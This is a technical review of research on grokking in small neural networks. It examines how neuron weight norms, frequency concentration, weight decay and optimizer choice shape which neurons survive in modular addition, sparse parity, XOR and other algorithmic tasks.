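The network uses one incoming list for both numbers, so it always gives the same answer to (a, b) and (b, a). By about step 1,000 it had memorized the training pairs whose mirror image was also in the training set, but its accuracy on the other training pairs had dropped to zero. It memorized those by about step 2,200. Test accuracy was then about 70%, but only because most test pairs were mirror images of training pairs. The network failed on all of the other test pairs (about 40), so only those pairs test generalization in this run.

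Generalization followed in two stages. In the first, up to about step 10,000, the test loss dropped sharply, while the average inverse participation ratio of the neurons' weights and the average norm both rose. In the second, the average norm fell slowly while test accuracy rose slowly toward 100%. Heatmaps of 20 neurons show that the waves at their minor frequencies faded in the steps after memorization.

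Weight decay could have mostly removed these waves during the first generalization stage. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay of 2, PyTorch's AdamW removes 0.02% of each weight per step. Over the stage's 7,800 steps, a wave that receives no gradient would shrink to 21% of its initial amplitude, or 4% of its initial squared weight.

The neuron norm can't reveal this process, as an invented example shows. A neuron has norm 10 at step 2,200, with 60% of its squared weight at its dominant frequency. The table compares two ways its weights might change by step 10,000:

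| | At step 2,200 | Minor waves fade | All waves grow equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared weight at the dominant frequency | 60 | 135 | 82 |
| Squared weight at other frequencies | 40 | 2 | 55 |
| Neuron norm | 10 | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Frequency concentration | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.60 |

In the middle column, the dominant wave grows by half while the others, which receive no gradient, decay. In the last column, every wave grows by 17%. The norm rises by the same amount in both columns, although only the neuron in the middle column has been pruned. Telling the two neurons apart requires the amplitudes or a ratio computed from them, such as frequency concentration.

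Frequency totals for the whole layer would not show the pruning either; we need the amplitude of each frequency in each neuron. In the blog post *Seeking an "Effective Loss" for Grokking in Modular Addition*, Chryseis Liu (2026) analyzed 251 checkpoints from a run with the same modulus, width, activation and weight decay. At one checkpoint, the root-mean-square incoming amplitudes of the first five frequencies, taken over all neurons, ranged only from 0.41 to 0.45. Measures of how much any one frequency dominated the layer also stayed fairly flat after the network generalized. We should expect this if each neuron keeps one frequency and different neurons keep different ones, because a frequency then loses weight in most neurons and gains it in a few.

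The average norm could also rise even if some neurons were dropping out. He and colleagues averaged the lengths of all the incoming and outgoing weight vectors, so their curve doesn't rule this out. The neurons in their full-table run had nearly equal amplitudes, which makes a large loss of neurons unlikely here, but that run had no weight decay. A plot of all 512 norms would show whether any neurons dropped out.

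Wang and colleagues' split between drive and decay could be extended to cover both kinds of pruning. Waves of different frequencies are orthogonal, so the same equation holds for the part of a neuron's weights at each frequency:

½ d‖θₖ‖²/dt = −⟨θₖ, ∇L⟩ − λ‖θₖ‖²,

where θₖ is the part at frequency k. A minor wave fades when its own drive falls below its own decay, even if the neuron as a whole is growing. Like the original, this equation is exact only for gradient flow.

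### A neuron-level score that mostly measures size

Chryseis Liu mainly wanted to find a single number, computed from the weights, that tracks generalization. For every neuron and frequency, the score multiplies the squared incoming amplitude, the squared outgoing amplitude and the cosine of the misalignment between their phases, then sums the products. The score peaked at epoch 9,400, and test accuracy reached 95% at epoch 10,400.

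The peak probably reflects the size of the weights rather than an early sign of generalization. The score depends on the fourth power of the amplitudes, so it should peak at about the time they do, and the average norm in He and colleagues' run began to fall at about step 10,000. Comparisons with simpler measures also suggest this. The score's correlation with test accuracy across checkpoints was 0.853, compared with 0.851 for a sum of frequency magnitudes that ignores phases and 0.939 for the parameter norm. Dividing the score by its maximum possible value removes the effect of size. Adding this normalized score to a regression on three measures of magnitude raised the explained variance only from 93.5% to 94.2%, and its coefficient was slightly negative.

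These results suggest that most of the score's apparent link to generalization in this run comes from magnitude. Phase alignment may still be important, because the size-free score was close to its maximum well before the network generalized and so had little variation left to explain the later rise in test accuracy.

The analysis gives a clearer reason to compute phases neuron by neuron. Chryseis Liu also tried summing all the neurons' waves at each frequency before measuring their phase. The score based on these pooled phases had a correlation of −0.21 with test accuracy. When the neurons' phases are spread around the circle, their waves nearly cancel, so the pooled phase depends on a tiny remainder. At one checkpoint, the pooled phases looked strongly aligned although the individual neurons' phases did not.

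### Norms by frequency cluster in a transformer

No published study appears to plot neuron norms by frequency cluster throughout the training of a reverse-engineered transformer. Nanda and colleagues sorted neurons by frequency in the trained network, but their plots over training show only quantities computed for whole matrices or the whole network.

The end of training partly indicates what such curves would look like. Sager and colleagues trained a transformer with Nanda and colleagues' settings and found a participation ratio of 0.955 among its 512 hidden neurons, averaged over six seeds. This puts the standard deviation of the outgoing norms at only about 22% of their mean, so few neurons drop out. Yet the neurons start with random weights, and most end up serving one of a few key frequencies. Most of the pruning in this transformer must therefore happen inside neurons or in the matrices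 they share, such as the embedding.

Public checkpoints make it possible to check this directly. 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition* contains a training run with 400 checkpoints, one every 100 epochs, for a one-layer transformer with p = 113, 512 hidden neurons and AdamW with a decay of 1. Test accuracy passed 90% at epoch 10,017. The accompanying analysis covers the embedding, where four frequencies ended up with 92% of the variance. They took shape at quite different times:

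| Frequency | 34 | 21 | 44 | 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance at epoch 1,000 | 4.7% | 2.8% | 2.2% | 2.4% |
| Share at generalization | 14.4% | 16.8% | 14.3% | 8.5% |
| Share at the end | 20.2% | 27.2% | 27.1% | 17.3% |
| Epoch by which the circle was clean | 4,100 | 8,400 | 9,600 | 10,300 |

Here, a circle counts as clean when more than 90% of the signal in that frequency's plane varies at the right frequency. Other frequencies grew and then disappeared. Frequency 25, for example, held 7% of the embedding's variance at epoch 12,000, after the network had generalized, but almost none by epoch 15,000. After that, the embedding hardly changed.

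To turn these checkpoints into norm curves, we would compute the neuron-to-output matrix W_L and group neurons by the dominant frequency of their columns, keeping those without a clear one in a separate group. At each checkpoint, we would then record the length of each neuron's column, its amplitude at the group's frequency and its combined amplitude at all other frequencies. If only the other amplitudes fall, the neuron is losing its minor frequencies, but if all three measurements fall together, it is dropping out. It would also help to record the raw outgoing norms, because a change in the unembedding can alter all of W_L at once.

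If we assign neurons to clusters by their final frequency, the amplitude at that frequency will tend to rise in the plot simply because we selected neurons where it ended up large. Assigning them at an earlier checkpoint and following them forward avoids this bias. A good test would be to select the neurons that frequency 25 dominates at epoch 12,000 and see whether they shrink or switch to one of the four surviving frequencies. The high participation ratio that Sager and colleagues reported suggests that they switch, but nobody seems to have checked.

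Clusters from one run can't be reused for another, even with the same seed. An earlier run by 575-lab, with identical settings and data, ended with five frequencies instead of four. The extra one was frequency 6, which the later run pruned. 575-lab attributes the difference to tiny rounding errors on the GPU, which grew over 40,000 steps.

### The order of events

Sager and colleagues' networks had essentially finished losing neurons by the time test accuracy reached 95%, so they did not generalize first and discard their spare neurons afterward. Test accuracy may still have started to rise before many neurons had dropped out, because the ratios are reported only for the end of memorization, the 95% mark, and later points.

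In He and colleagues' run, test loss fell sharply while the average neuron norm was still rising, so a falling average norm can't have started generalization in that network. Minor frequencies faded during that drop in test loss, so their fading has the right timing to be a cause. In Wang and colleagues' network, concentrated neurons grew as accuracy improved, but the scatter plots don't track individual neurons from one epoch to the next, so we can't tell whether the largest neurons at epoch 2,000 were already larger than the others at epoch 500.

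Starting norms are unlikely to predict which neurons survive, because they differ by only about 4%. According to the theory, the amplitude and phase alignment of a neuron's best wave should matter more. Wang and colleagues' small test with p = 7 supports the theory's predictions about which frequency comes to dominate a neuron, but did not cover which neurons survive in a large network.

We also can't tell from the timing whether generalization depends on losing neurons. Weak neurons might shrink because the wave solution has made them unnecessary, or their disappearance might help that solution replace the memorized answers. Either would produce the time course that Sager and colleagues recorded. Distinguishing them requires keeping the weak neurons from shrinking and checking whether the network still generalizes.

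## Experiments that change how weight is shared among neurons

Networks can generalize on modular addition even when none of their neurons can fade. Sager and colleagues showed this for p = 31 by rescaling each first-layer hidden neuron's outgoing weights to a fixed norm after every training step, much as the clamp experiment did for the total norm. They left the gradients unchanged. Half of the neurons had norms about 18% smaller than the other half, which gives a participation ratio of 0.99. Test accuracy averaged 97.6%, compared with 99.5% in ordinary training. Letting weak neurons disappear might still make generalization faster or slightly more accurate.

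### Giving every neuron an equally long gradient

To find out why neurons normally fade, Sager and colleagues changed the gradients instead. At each step, a neuron's incoming weights have their own gradient vector. Its direction determines how the weights change relative to one another. Its length, which they call the neuron's credit, measures how strongly the loss responds to those weights. In ordinary training, some neurons have much shorter gradients than others. Credit equalization replaces the gradient gⱼ of neuron j with

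g̃ⱼ = (gⱼ / ‖gⱼ‖) × [(1 − β)‖gⱼ‖ + βḡ],

where ḡ is the average gradient length in the layer and β runs from 0 (ordinary training) to 1 (all gradients equally long). For example, if the average length is 1 and a neuron's gradient is (0.06, 0.08), which has length 0.1, full equalization turns it into (0.6, 0.8). The direction stays the same, so a small step along it still reduces the loss.

The rescaling happens before Adam processes the gradients, and only for the incoming weights of the first hidden layer. The participation ratio comes from the same neurons' outgoing weights, whose gradients are left alone, so the method doesn't guarantee an even spread. These are averages over three or four networks:

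| | Ordinary training | Full equalization |
|---|---|---|
| Effective neuron count, out of 256 | 154 | 254 |
| Nearly unused neurons | 84 | 0 |
| Total weight norm | 26.10 | 26.65 |
| Test accuracy | 0.998 | 0.976 |

The two networks have nearly the same training loss, and their total norms differ by only 2%. A plot of the total norm would therefore barely distinguish them, even though a third of the neurons are nearly unused in one network and none are nearly unused in the other.

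The lower test accuracy doesn't seem to be an unavoidable result of keeping every neuron in use. At β = 0.25, no neuron was nearly unused and accuracy was still 99.7%. In layers of 2,048 neurons, ordinary and fully equalized networks both reached 99.8%, although the effective neuron count was 332 in the ordinary networks and 2,046 in the equalized ones. But equalization delayed generalization. In one set of runs, the ordinary networks passed 95% test accuracy between epochs 750 and 1,500, and the equalized ones only after epoch 1,500.

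Both the ordinary and the equalized networks use waves to add. For both kinds, a sum of waves in a + b − c, fitted to the logits on the training pairs, classified every held-out pair correctly on its own. The equalized networks rely on more frequencies, however. Keeping only the eight strongest of the 15 input frequencies left test accuracy at 97% in the ordinary networks and 86% in the equalized ones. Keeping eight random frequencies left it at 58% and 64%, respectively.

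Equalization also didn't prevent individual neurons from specializing. The frequency concentration of incoming weights averaged 0.67 in ordinary networks and 0.88 in equalized ones. The nearly unused neurons in ordinary networks may explain the gap. If the other 172 neurons in an ordinary network also averaged 0.88, the 84 weak ones would need to average only about 0.22, close to the 0.17 expected from random weights with 15 frequencies. If so, the weak neurons faded without ever developing a clean wave.

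None of the published measurements splits the outgoing norms by frequency. The outgoing weights lead to second-layer neurons, which have no natural order, and the input frequencies are ranked by totals over all neurons. The experiments therefore show how many neurons keep their weight, but not which frequency clusters gain or lose it.

### What keeps a neuron in use

Adam rescales the gradient and coupled decay together, so making both ten times larger hardly changes the step. Equalization should therefore work mainly by changing the size of a neuron's gradient relative to its decay.

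Sager and colleagues tested this by scaling the two terms separately. Let s be the factor by which full equalization multiplies a neuron's gradient, so that s = 10 for a gradient a tenth of the average length. Dividing that neuron's decay by 10 changes the ratio just as much as multiplying its gradient by 10. Multiplying both by 10 leaves the ratio alone. They recalculated s for every neuron at every step and trained five networks in each condition:

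| Change to each neuron's update | Participation ratio | Nearly unused neurons | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.606 | 84 | 0.995 |
| Gradient multiplied by s | 0.993 | 0 | 0.976 |
| Decay divided by s | 0.993 | 0 | 0.979 |
| Both multiplied by s | 0.574 | 92 | 0.996 |

Changing the decay alone has the full effect, and equalizing the gradients has no effect if each neuron's ratio of gradient to decay stays fixed. A neuron in this network stays in use when its gradient is large relative to its decay. This resembles Wang and colleagues' equation, in which a neuron grows only while its drive exceeds its decay. But the drive includes only the part of the gradient that would lengthen the weight vector, while credit is the length of the whole gradient.

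Small differences between neurons can reinforce themselves. The gradient of a neuron's incoming weights is proportional to the size of its outgoing weights. A neuron that loses outgoing weight therefore gets a smaller gradient, and weight decay then has more effect on its incoming weights relative to that gradient.

A reshuffling experiment supports this account. At each step, the researchers kept the usual set of unequal gradient lengths but assigned them to neurons at random. The participation ratio rose to 0.992, so unequal gradients concentrate the weight only when the same neurons keep getting the short ones. In another experiment, they gave each neuron a fixed share of the total gradient length, chosen at random before training. Assigned lengths with participation ratios of 0.60 and 0.80 led to outgoing norms with ratios of 0.64 and 0.82, respectively, after training. Neurons with short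 assigned gradients ended up small even though the assignment was independent of their starting weights, which is good evidence that short gradients cause small norms and not just the reverse.

Equal incoming norms don't have the same effect. When the researchers held every neuron's incoming norm fixed without changing the gradients, the participation ratio reached only 0.66. In ordinary training, it stayed between 0.53 and 0.63 as they varied the learning rate and weight decay.

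Like weight decay, the small constant ε (here 10⁻⁸) that Adam adds to its denominator can outweigh a gradient. In a transformer with 4,096 hidden neurons, trained with AdamW, the gradients eventually became much smaller than ε. Adam then stopped compensating for their size, and weight decay outweighed the updates to neurons with especially small gradients. Equalizing the gradients raised the participation ratio from 0.61 to 0.99, and dividing ε by each neuron's factor s instead raised it to 0.98. The explanation is less complete in this case, because equalizing the gradients while holding their ratio to ε fixed still raised the participation ratio to 0.82.

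The third such term is decay on a neuron's gain, a trainable number that multiplies its signal in layers such as layer normalization. When the modular-addition network used layer normalization, the participation ratio was only 0.37, and equalizing the incoming gradients didn't raise it. Adjusting the decay of each neuron's gain and outgoing weights raised it to 0.997. Equalizing one set of gradients therefore doesn't always fix the problem of unused neurons.

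### Each neuron needs its own factor

Sager and colleagues also divided the layer into groups whose members share one scaling factor, chosen so that every group has the same average gradient length. Groups of eight or more neurons hardly changed the spread of weight:

| Neurons per group | 256 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio, measured | 0.602 | 0.623 | 0.695 | 0.753 | 0.992 |
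| Participation ratio, simplified model | 0.602 | 0.674 | 0.737 | 0.834 | 1.000 |

Rescaling the gradients of all neurons in a group by the same factor preserves their relative lengths, so a gradient twice as long as another is still twice as long afterward. Even in groups of two, the gradients remain unequal enough for some neurons to fall behind.

The simplified model in the last row is a linear network in which each neuron has one incoming and one outgoing weight, which start equal. Each neuron contributes the product of its two weights, and training pushes the sum of these contributions to 1. Ordinary gradient descent multiplies every weight by the same factor, while equalization adds the same amount to each. Suppose one neuron's weights start at 0.1 and another's at 0.2, so the neurons initially contribute 0.01 and 0.04. Ordinary training ends with contributions of 0.20 and 0.80, while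 equalized training ends with 0.43 and 0.57.

The researchers set the model's initial inequality to the value measured for the whole layer, and the model then roughly reproduces the curve for smaller groups. But the model has neither Adam nor weight decay, and the decay experiment shows that both are central to what happens in the real network. The similarity between the curves is therefore weak evidence about the cause.

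The Lion optimizer takes steps of the same size for every neuron, but its participation ratio was only 0.54 because it processed the gradient and coupled decay together. A neuron with a small gradient therefore still took a full-sized step, mostly toward zero. Adam-mini, which scales each neuron's update as a unit, had a ratio of 0.59 for the same reason. Nero, which also normalizes each neuron's gradient, had a ratio of 0.99. Sager and colleagues count Nero as support for normalizing neurons one by one, but they ran it without weight decay, and by their own condition the absence of decay should already protect most neurons.

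### Redistributing weight after grokking

The spread of weight can also change after a network has generalized. Sager and colleagues trained networks normally for 20,000 epochs and then switched on full equalization. The participation ratio rose from 0.60 to above 0.95 within 300 epochs and later reached 0.99, while test accuracy stayed above 98%. In copies that continued with ordinary training, the ratio stayed near 0.60.

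The effect on the output also became more evenly spread across neurons. The participation ratio, calculated from how much deleting each neuron changed the correct answer's logit, was 0.72 after the switch and 0.40 in the copies that continued normally.

The reverse switch was much slower. After 30,000 epochs of ordinary training, networks that had started with equalization had dropped from 0.99 to 0.72 and were still falling. The feedback between outgoing weights and gradients may explain the difference in speed. When all neurons have similar outgoing weights, none starts with a much shorter gradient, so any neuron takes longer to fall far behind.

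### Whether large neurons matter more

If outgoing norm measures importance, deleting the largest neurons should do the most damage. Sager and colleagues deleted up to 80% of the first hidden layer without retraining and recorded test accuracy along the way. They summarize each curve by its deletion tolerance, which is the average accuracy over that range:

| Order of deletion | Ordinary training | Full equalization |
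|---|---|---|
| Smallest norm first | 0.949 | 0.718 |
| Random | 0.674 | 0.770 |
| Largest norm first | 0.332 | 0.581 |

In the ordinary networks, a neuron's weight norm is a good guide to how much it matters. Deleting the neurons with the largest norms first harms performance far more than deleting neurons at random. If those with the smallest norms are deleted first, 62% of the layer (about 159 neurons) can be removed before accuracy falls below 90%. That is nearly twice the number of neurons that count as nearly unused, so many neurons with moderate norms are also dispensable.

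In the equalized networks, where norms differ by only about a tenth, a neuron's norm is a poor indicator of how much accuracy depends on it. Deleting the smallest neurons first brings accuracy below 90% after just over 20% are removed, which is slightly worse than deleting neurons at random. This may be because neurons of similar norm tend to represent the same frequency, but testing this would require norms sorted by frequency cluster.

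Many neurons in the equalized networks can still be removed. The researchers repeatedly deleted the neuron whose removal raised the training loss least. In layers of 2,048 neurons, equalized networks kept 95% test accuracy with an average of 171 neurons chosen this way, but needed 1,692 when neurons were deleted in order of norm. Ordinary networks needed 73 and 143, respectively. The effective neuron count therefore describes how weight is spread and can greatly overstate how many neurons the network needs.

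The number of neurons a network needs also depends on how it was trained. A 256-neuron network trained normally with Adam needed 82 neurons to stay within two percentage points of its original accuracy, compared with 95 for AdamW and 146 for equalization. A network with a decaying gain on each neuron needed only 25. All of these networks learned the same task, so modular addition has no single circuit size.

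Doshi and colleagues instead ranked neurons by inverse participation ratio, in a network trained without regularization on data with 35% random labels. The network had learned both the addition rule and the random labels. Deleting the neurons with the least concentrated frequencies lowered accuracy on the randomly labeled pairs but left test accuracy high. Deleting the most concentrated neurons first had the opposite effect. Frequency concentration can thus indicate whether a neuron helps compute the rule or stores individual answers, whereas either kind of neuron could have a large norm.

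### What unused neurons are good for

The nearly unused neurons contribute almost nothing to addition, but they help a network learn a related task. Sager and colleagues took networks that had grokked addition and trained them on subtraction. Ordinary networks took an average of 640 epochs to reach 90% test accuracy, and equalized networks took 1,540. Networks trained on subtraction from random weights took 1,410, so learning addition first helped only the networks with spare neurons.

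To measure how much those unused neurons matter, the researchers removed them before the switch to subtraction by setting all their weights and biases to zero. A ReLU neuron zeroed this way receives no gradient, so it cannot recover. Accuracy on addition stayed at 99.6%, but learning subtraction took 1,204 epochs instead of 652. In the same experiment, equalized networks took 1,480 epochs. The unused neurons therefore account for about two thirds of the ordinary networks' advantage. The rest may come from having to change a smaller share of the neurons that addition uses.

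Subtraction needs the same input frequencies as addition but combines them differently, so it can use new hidden neurons. For (a + b + 7) mod p, only the output weights have to change, and the two kinds of network learned it about equally fast, in 204 and 224 epochs. Multiplication doesn't use the same waves, and both kinds took longer to learn it than a new network did.

### Why some networks lose most of their neurons

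Well before anyone studied grokking, Yaguchi, Suzuki and colleagues (2018) found in *Adam Induces Implicit Weight Sparsity in Rectifier Neural Networks* that Adam with coupled decay can shrink all of a neuron's incoming weights to practically zero. This happened to 70% of the neurons in networks with 1,000 hidden ReLU neurons trained to recognize handwritten digits. It happened to none with gradient descent plus momentum, or with Adam and no decay, and accuracy was about the same in all three cases. They attributed the shrinkage to these neurons responding to few images and so receiving little gradient apart from the decay term.

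*On Implicit Filter Level Sparsity in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Mehta, Kim and Theobalt, 2018) compared coupled and decoupled decay in networks whose filters are the counterparts of neurons. When the networks were trained with Adam to sort small photographs into ten classes, about 70% of the filters were emptied with coupled decay and 40% with decoupled decay. With 100 classes, the figures were 47% and 3%.

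A theoretical result in *Rotational Equilibrium* (Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi, 2023) is consistent with this. The paper calculates the norm at which gradient steps and weight decay balance. Under AdamW, this norm doesn't depend on the size of a neuron's gradients. Under Adam with coupled decay, it grows with the cube root of their size, so gradients eight times smaller halve the norm. The calculation assumes that random noise dominates the gradients and that rescaling a neuron's incoming weights doesn't affect the output. Most of the modular-addition networks here use all their training data at every step and have no normalization layers, so only the direction of the effect applies to them.

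The survival condition can also be compared with the numbers of neurons lost in different studies of modular addition. None of these studies was designed for the comparison, so it is only a rough test:

| Network | Optimizer and decay | Neurons lost |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, GELU | Adam, coupled | most of 2,000 |
| Sager and colleagues, ReLU | Adam, coupled | 84 of 256 |
| Sager and colleagues, ReLU | AdamW | few (participation ratio 0.91) |
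| Sager and colleagues, transformer with Nanda and colleagues' settings | AdamW | few (participation ratio 0.955) |
| Swaroop, ReLU | AdamW | about 23 of 256 |
| Swaroop, squared activation | AdamW | about 47% |
| He and colleagues, ReLU, full table | AdamW, no decay | almost none |

Six of the seven rows fit. The networks with coupled decay lose many neurons, and those with AdamW and ReLU lose few. The network from He and colleagues has no decay, so hardly anything pulls its weaker neurons toward zero. Wang and colleagues' network probably loses more neurons than Sager and colleagues' partly because it is much wider.

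Swaroop's networks with squared activation are the exception, losing nearly half of their neurons under AdamW. Adam's ε could be responsible. When a neuron shrinks tenfold, its gradients shrink about a hundredfold with squared activation but only tenfold with ReLU, so they are more likely to fall below ε with squared activation. Doshi and colleagues' results are at least compatible with this. Under very strong decay, some of their networks generalized and then collapsed toward zero weights, but only with activation functions of degree above one, such as x², and with adaptive optimizers such as AdamW. However, ordinary weight decay already favors a few large neurons when the activation is squared, so ε may not be needed to explain Swaroop's result. Repeating Swaroop's runs with a much smaller ε would help separate these explanations.

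The condition also doesn't explain why equalizing the gradients under AdamW slightly raised the participation ratio in Sager and colleagues' main network, from 0.91 to 0.96. Neither coupled decay nor ε should matter much there.

The optimizer therefore seems to explain much of the disagreement about how many neurons end up large, but a direct test would compare optimizers within Wang and colleagues' set-up. They report that Adam suppressed the random labels better than AdamW did. That would make sense if Adam's coupled weight decay removes the neurons that store individual answers, while AdamW keeps more of them. Recording every neuron's norm in both sets of runs would show whether this happens.

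## Whether the pattern holds for other tasks, architectures and language models

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from networks that add numbers modulo p. It supports three claims: a few neurons grow while most shrink, the growing neurons compute the general rule, and their weights match patterns that a theorist could have listed before training, which for modular addition are sine and cosine waves. These claims need not all hold in the same network. For example, a network that memorized its data with a few very large neurons would satisfy only the first.

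### Sparse parity

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, tracked individual neurons on sparse parity, a task with no cyclic order and therefore no Fourier frequencies. An input is a string of 40 values, each +1 or −1, and the right answer is the product of the values at three fixed positions. The network has one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons and learns from 1,000 random strings by plain stochastic gradient descent with a weight decay of 0.01. It fits those strings early, but its accuracy on new ones stays near chance until it suddenly jumps to 100%.

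Merrill and colleagues identified the neurons that determined the output by deleting neurons in order of incoming norm, smallest first, as long as every prediction stayed the same. The number left fell by orders of magnitude as the network generalized, ending at six in three runs and eight in the other two.

Merrill and colleagues then traced these six or eight neurons back through training. For most of the run, their average norm was about the same as that of the other neurons, or of a random group of equal size. Shortly before the network generalized, it began to rise rapidly, while the norms of the other neurons slowly fell. Neurons chosen for their final importance are likely to end up large, but that doesn't explain why their norms stayed level with the rest for so long and rose just before generalization. Merrill and colleagues also followed the neurons that dominated when training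 accuracy first passed 98%. Their norms grew slightly and then shrank.

Memorization and generalization therefore use largely different neurons in this network, and most of the pruning removes whole neurons. In He and colleagues' addition network, minor frequencies instead faded within neurons that stayed in use.

There is good evidence that the growing neurons implement the general solution. As the network generalizes, these neurons alone come to reproduce its test-set predictions, while the remaining neurons get worse at this. Merrill and colleagues think norm growth probably causes this switch, but they did not test the idea by holding norms fixed.

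Networks can learn parity without a few neurons having much larger norms than the rest. Sager and colleagues trained networks on strings of 20 bits, three of them relevant. With about 2,000 training examples, the participation ratio of the outgoing norms was 0.15 in ordinary training and 0.96 with full credit equalization, and test accuracy was 100% both times. With about 300 examples, the ratios were 0.08 and 0.89, and equalization lowered accuracy only to 98.8%. These networks generalized without a delay, so we can't infer from them whether norm growth triggered the jump in Merrill and colleagues' networks.

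Merrill and colleagues didn't use Adam, so it can't have caused the concentration they saw. A likely explanation is their hinge loss, which is zero for any training string whose output has the right sign and a size of at least 1. If the loss is zero for every string, the gradient is zero too, and weight decay shrinks all weights by the same fraction. The outputs also shrink, until some fall below 1 in size and the gradient returns. A neuron that helps with many of these strings then gets a larger gradient than one that helps with only a few. This again fits the condition that a neuron survives if its gradient is large relative to its decay.

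The final counts of six and eight match two solutions that Merrill and colleagues constructed by hand. Three bits have eight possible combinations, so eight neurons can recognize one combination each, and a modified version needs only six. There is also a solution with four. If X is the sum of the three relevant values, it can be −3, −1, 1 or 3, and the right answers are −1, 1, −1 and 1. The formula

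1 + 2 ReLU(X − 1) − ReLU(X + 1) − ReLU(−X − 1)

gives exactly these answers, with one neuron supplying the constant. None of the five runs found it, so training with weight decay did not reach the smallest possible number of neurons. The match with the larger solutions is suggestive, but Merrill and colleagues present it as speculation.

For parity, we could also predict the pattern before training, since the useful neurons should put their incoming weight on the three relevant positions. In random starting weights, those positions hold on average 3/40 (7.5%) of a neuron's squared incoming weight. Plotting this share against the norm would match Wang and colleagues' plot of frequency concentration. Merrill and colleagues compared only the number of surviving neurons with their constructions, so the evidence linking growth to a known pattern remains indirect.

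### XOR and its own set of waves

Wang and colleagues tested that link directly on XOR, an operation that compares two binary numbers digit by digit and writes a 1 wherever they differ. For example, 5 is 101 and 3 is 011, so 5 XOR 3 is 110, or 6. They used the numbers from 0 to 63, which fit in six binary digits.

Their theory derives the expected patterns from the operation. In modular addition, these are the waves that keep their frequency under every shift round the circle. In XOR, fixing a means that the answer is b with certain binary digits flipped. The expected patterns are therefore Hadamard waves, because flipping any digit either leaves such a wave unchanged or reverses its sign. Each Hadamard wave corresponds to a set of digit positions, and equals +1 for numbers with an even number of 1s at those positions and −1 for the rest. The wave for the last digit alone alternates between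 +1 and −1. Six digits give 64 waves, including the constant one.

A Hadamard wave has a sign but no phase, so phase alignment becomes a condition on signs. Let x, y and z be a neuron's signed amplitudes at one pattern in its two incoming lists and its outgoing list. The growth equations are then

x′ = Cyz − λx, y′ = Cxz − λy, z′ = Cxy − λz.

All three amplitudes tend to grow when the product xyz is positive and shrink when it is negative. Without weight decay, their squares fall at the same rate, so the smallest amplitude reaches zero first and changes sign, after which all three grow. A negative product therefore delays growth, much as a bad starting phase does in modular addition, and weight decay could eliminate the wave during the delay.

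The trained network matched the prediction. At the start of training, the strongest Hadamard wave accounted for only about a tenth of a neuron's squared weight in each list. During training, some neurons came to have more than 70% of their squared outgoing weight at a single Hadamard wave and the same dominant wave in all three lists. The weight norms of these neurons also grew. Wang and colleagues describe the correlation between norm and concentration as high but give no coefficient.

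This is the best evidence outside modular addition that growing neurons line up with a basis known in advance, because the basis follows from the operation alone. It is weaker evidence that those neurons compute the answer, because Wang and colleagues plotted the number of these neurons alongside test accuracy but did not delete them or measure how much different training examples contributed to their growth.

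The result also shows why the choice of basis matters when measuring concentration. The Hadamard wave for the leading digit is +1 from 0 to 31 and −1 from 32 to 63, and a neuron with this square-wave pattern would have a Fourier concentration of 0.81. Other Hadamard waves are spread over more Fourier frequencies, so a neuron that follows only one of them could look like a mixture when measured in the Fourier basis.

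### Other operations and images

Sager and colleagues measured how evenly finished networks spread their outgoing norms on several other tasks. These are the participation ratios for the first hidden layer:

| Task | Ordinary training | Full equalization |
|---|---|---|
| Addition mod 31 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Subtraction mod 31 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Multiplication mod 31 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| Composing permutations of five objects | 0.70 | 0.97 |
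| Sparse parity, about 2,000 examples | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Weight norm therefore often concentrates in fewer neurons on small algorithmic tasks, but the degree varies. This hardly happens on the digits, where a ratio of 0.992 means the norms differ by only about 9% of their mean. That network learned from 1,000 images and generalized without a delay. The table covers only the end of training, so it doesn't show whether the neurons with large norms grew or merely shrank less than the others.

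Sines and cosines are also the natural patterns for multiplication mod 31 if we order the nonzero numbers as powers of 3. Every nonzero number mod 31 is such a power, so multiplying two of them means adding their exponents mod 30. For instance, 9 × 27 is 3² × 3³ = 3⁵, which is 26 mod 31. Zero needs separate treatment. A Fourier transform over the usual order 0, 1, 2, … would not show these patterns. Sager and colleagues checked the learned algorithm only for addition, so their results for multiplication concern the spread of norms, not the patterns in the weights.

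Permutations are a harder case because the order of composition matters. Simple waves can't split the task of composing the 120 permutations of five objects into independent parts, as they can for addition. Group representations, which assign a matrix to each permutation, are used instead. According to Sager and colleagues, Chughtai and colleagues (2023) described the networks' solutions using these representations and found that different runs learned different ones, in different orders. Researchers can therefore use theory to list the candidate representations in advance, but not to predict which ones a particular network will use.

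Large neurons were especially important in the permutation networks. These networks had a deletion tolerance of 0.485 when neurons were deleted at random and 0.149 when the largest were deleted first, compared with 0.674 and 0.332 for the addition networks. So outgoing norm is a good guide to a neuron's importance in both tasks, even though the permutation networks spread their norms slightly more evenly.

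In transformers, width seems to matter more than the modulus. With Nanda and colleagues' settings, changing p from 113 to 97 left the participation ratio at about 0.96, while doubling the model's width lowered it to 0.90. The transformer with 4,096 hidden neurons, trained with p = 31, had a ratio of 0.61, which rose to 0.82 when weight decay was applied to the weight matrices but not the normalization layers. The last two networks also used a different training schedule and more of the addition table, so comparing them with the others doesn't isolate the effect of width.

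### Learning without a delay

A network can learn waves without grokking. In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) trained one-hidden-layer ReLU networks on 70% of the addition table mod 113, varying only the scale of the starting weights. Networks with larger starting weights fitted the training data long before they generalized, while those with smaller ones improved on the training and test data at about the same time.

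Both the grokking networks and the others learned neurons with mostly one frequency. The mean inverse participation ratio was 0.43 in the grokking networks and 0.53 in the others, and a single-frequency neuron scores about 0.5 in Manning-Coe and colleagues' calculation. So wave-like neurons don't show that a network generalized late. Neuron norms weren't recorded, so we don't know whether the same proportion of neurons grew in each group.

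The networks did differ in how many individual weights could be removed without hurting test accuracy. Manning-Coe and colleagues set the smallest weights in each layer to zero and measured test accuracy as they removed more. Among networks that learned without a delay, those with smaller starting weights tolerated more pruning but had a higher training loss. Among the grokking networks, the starting scale made no significant difference. The effect disappeared when they increased the batch size from 64 to 200, so it isn't a general advantage of learning without a delay.

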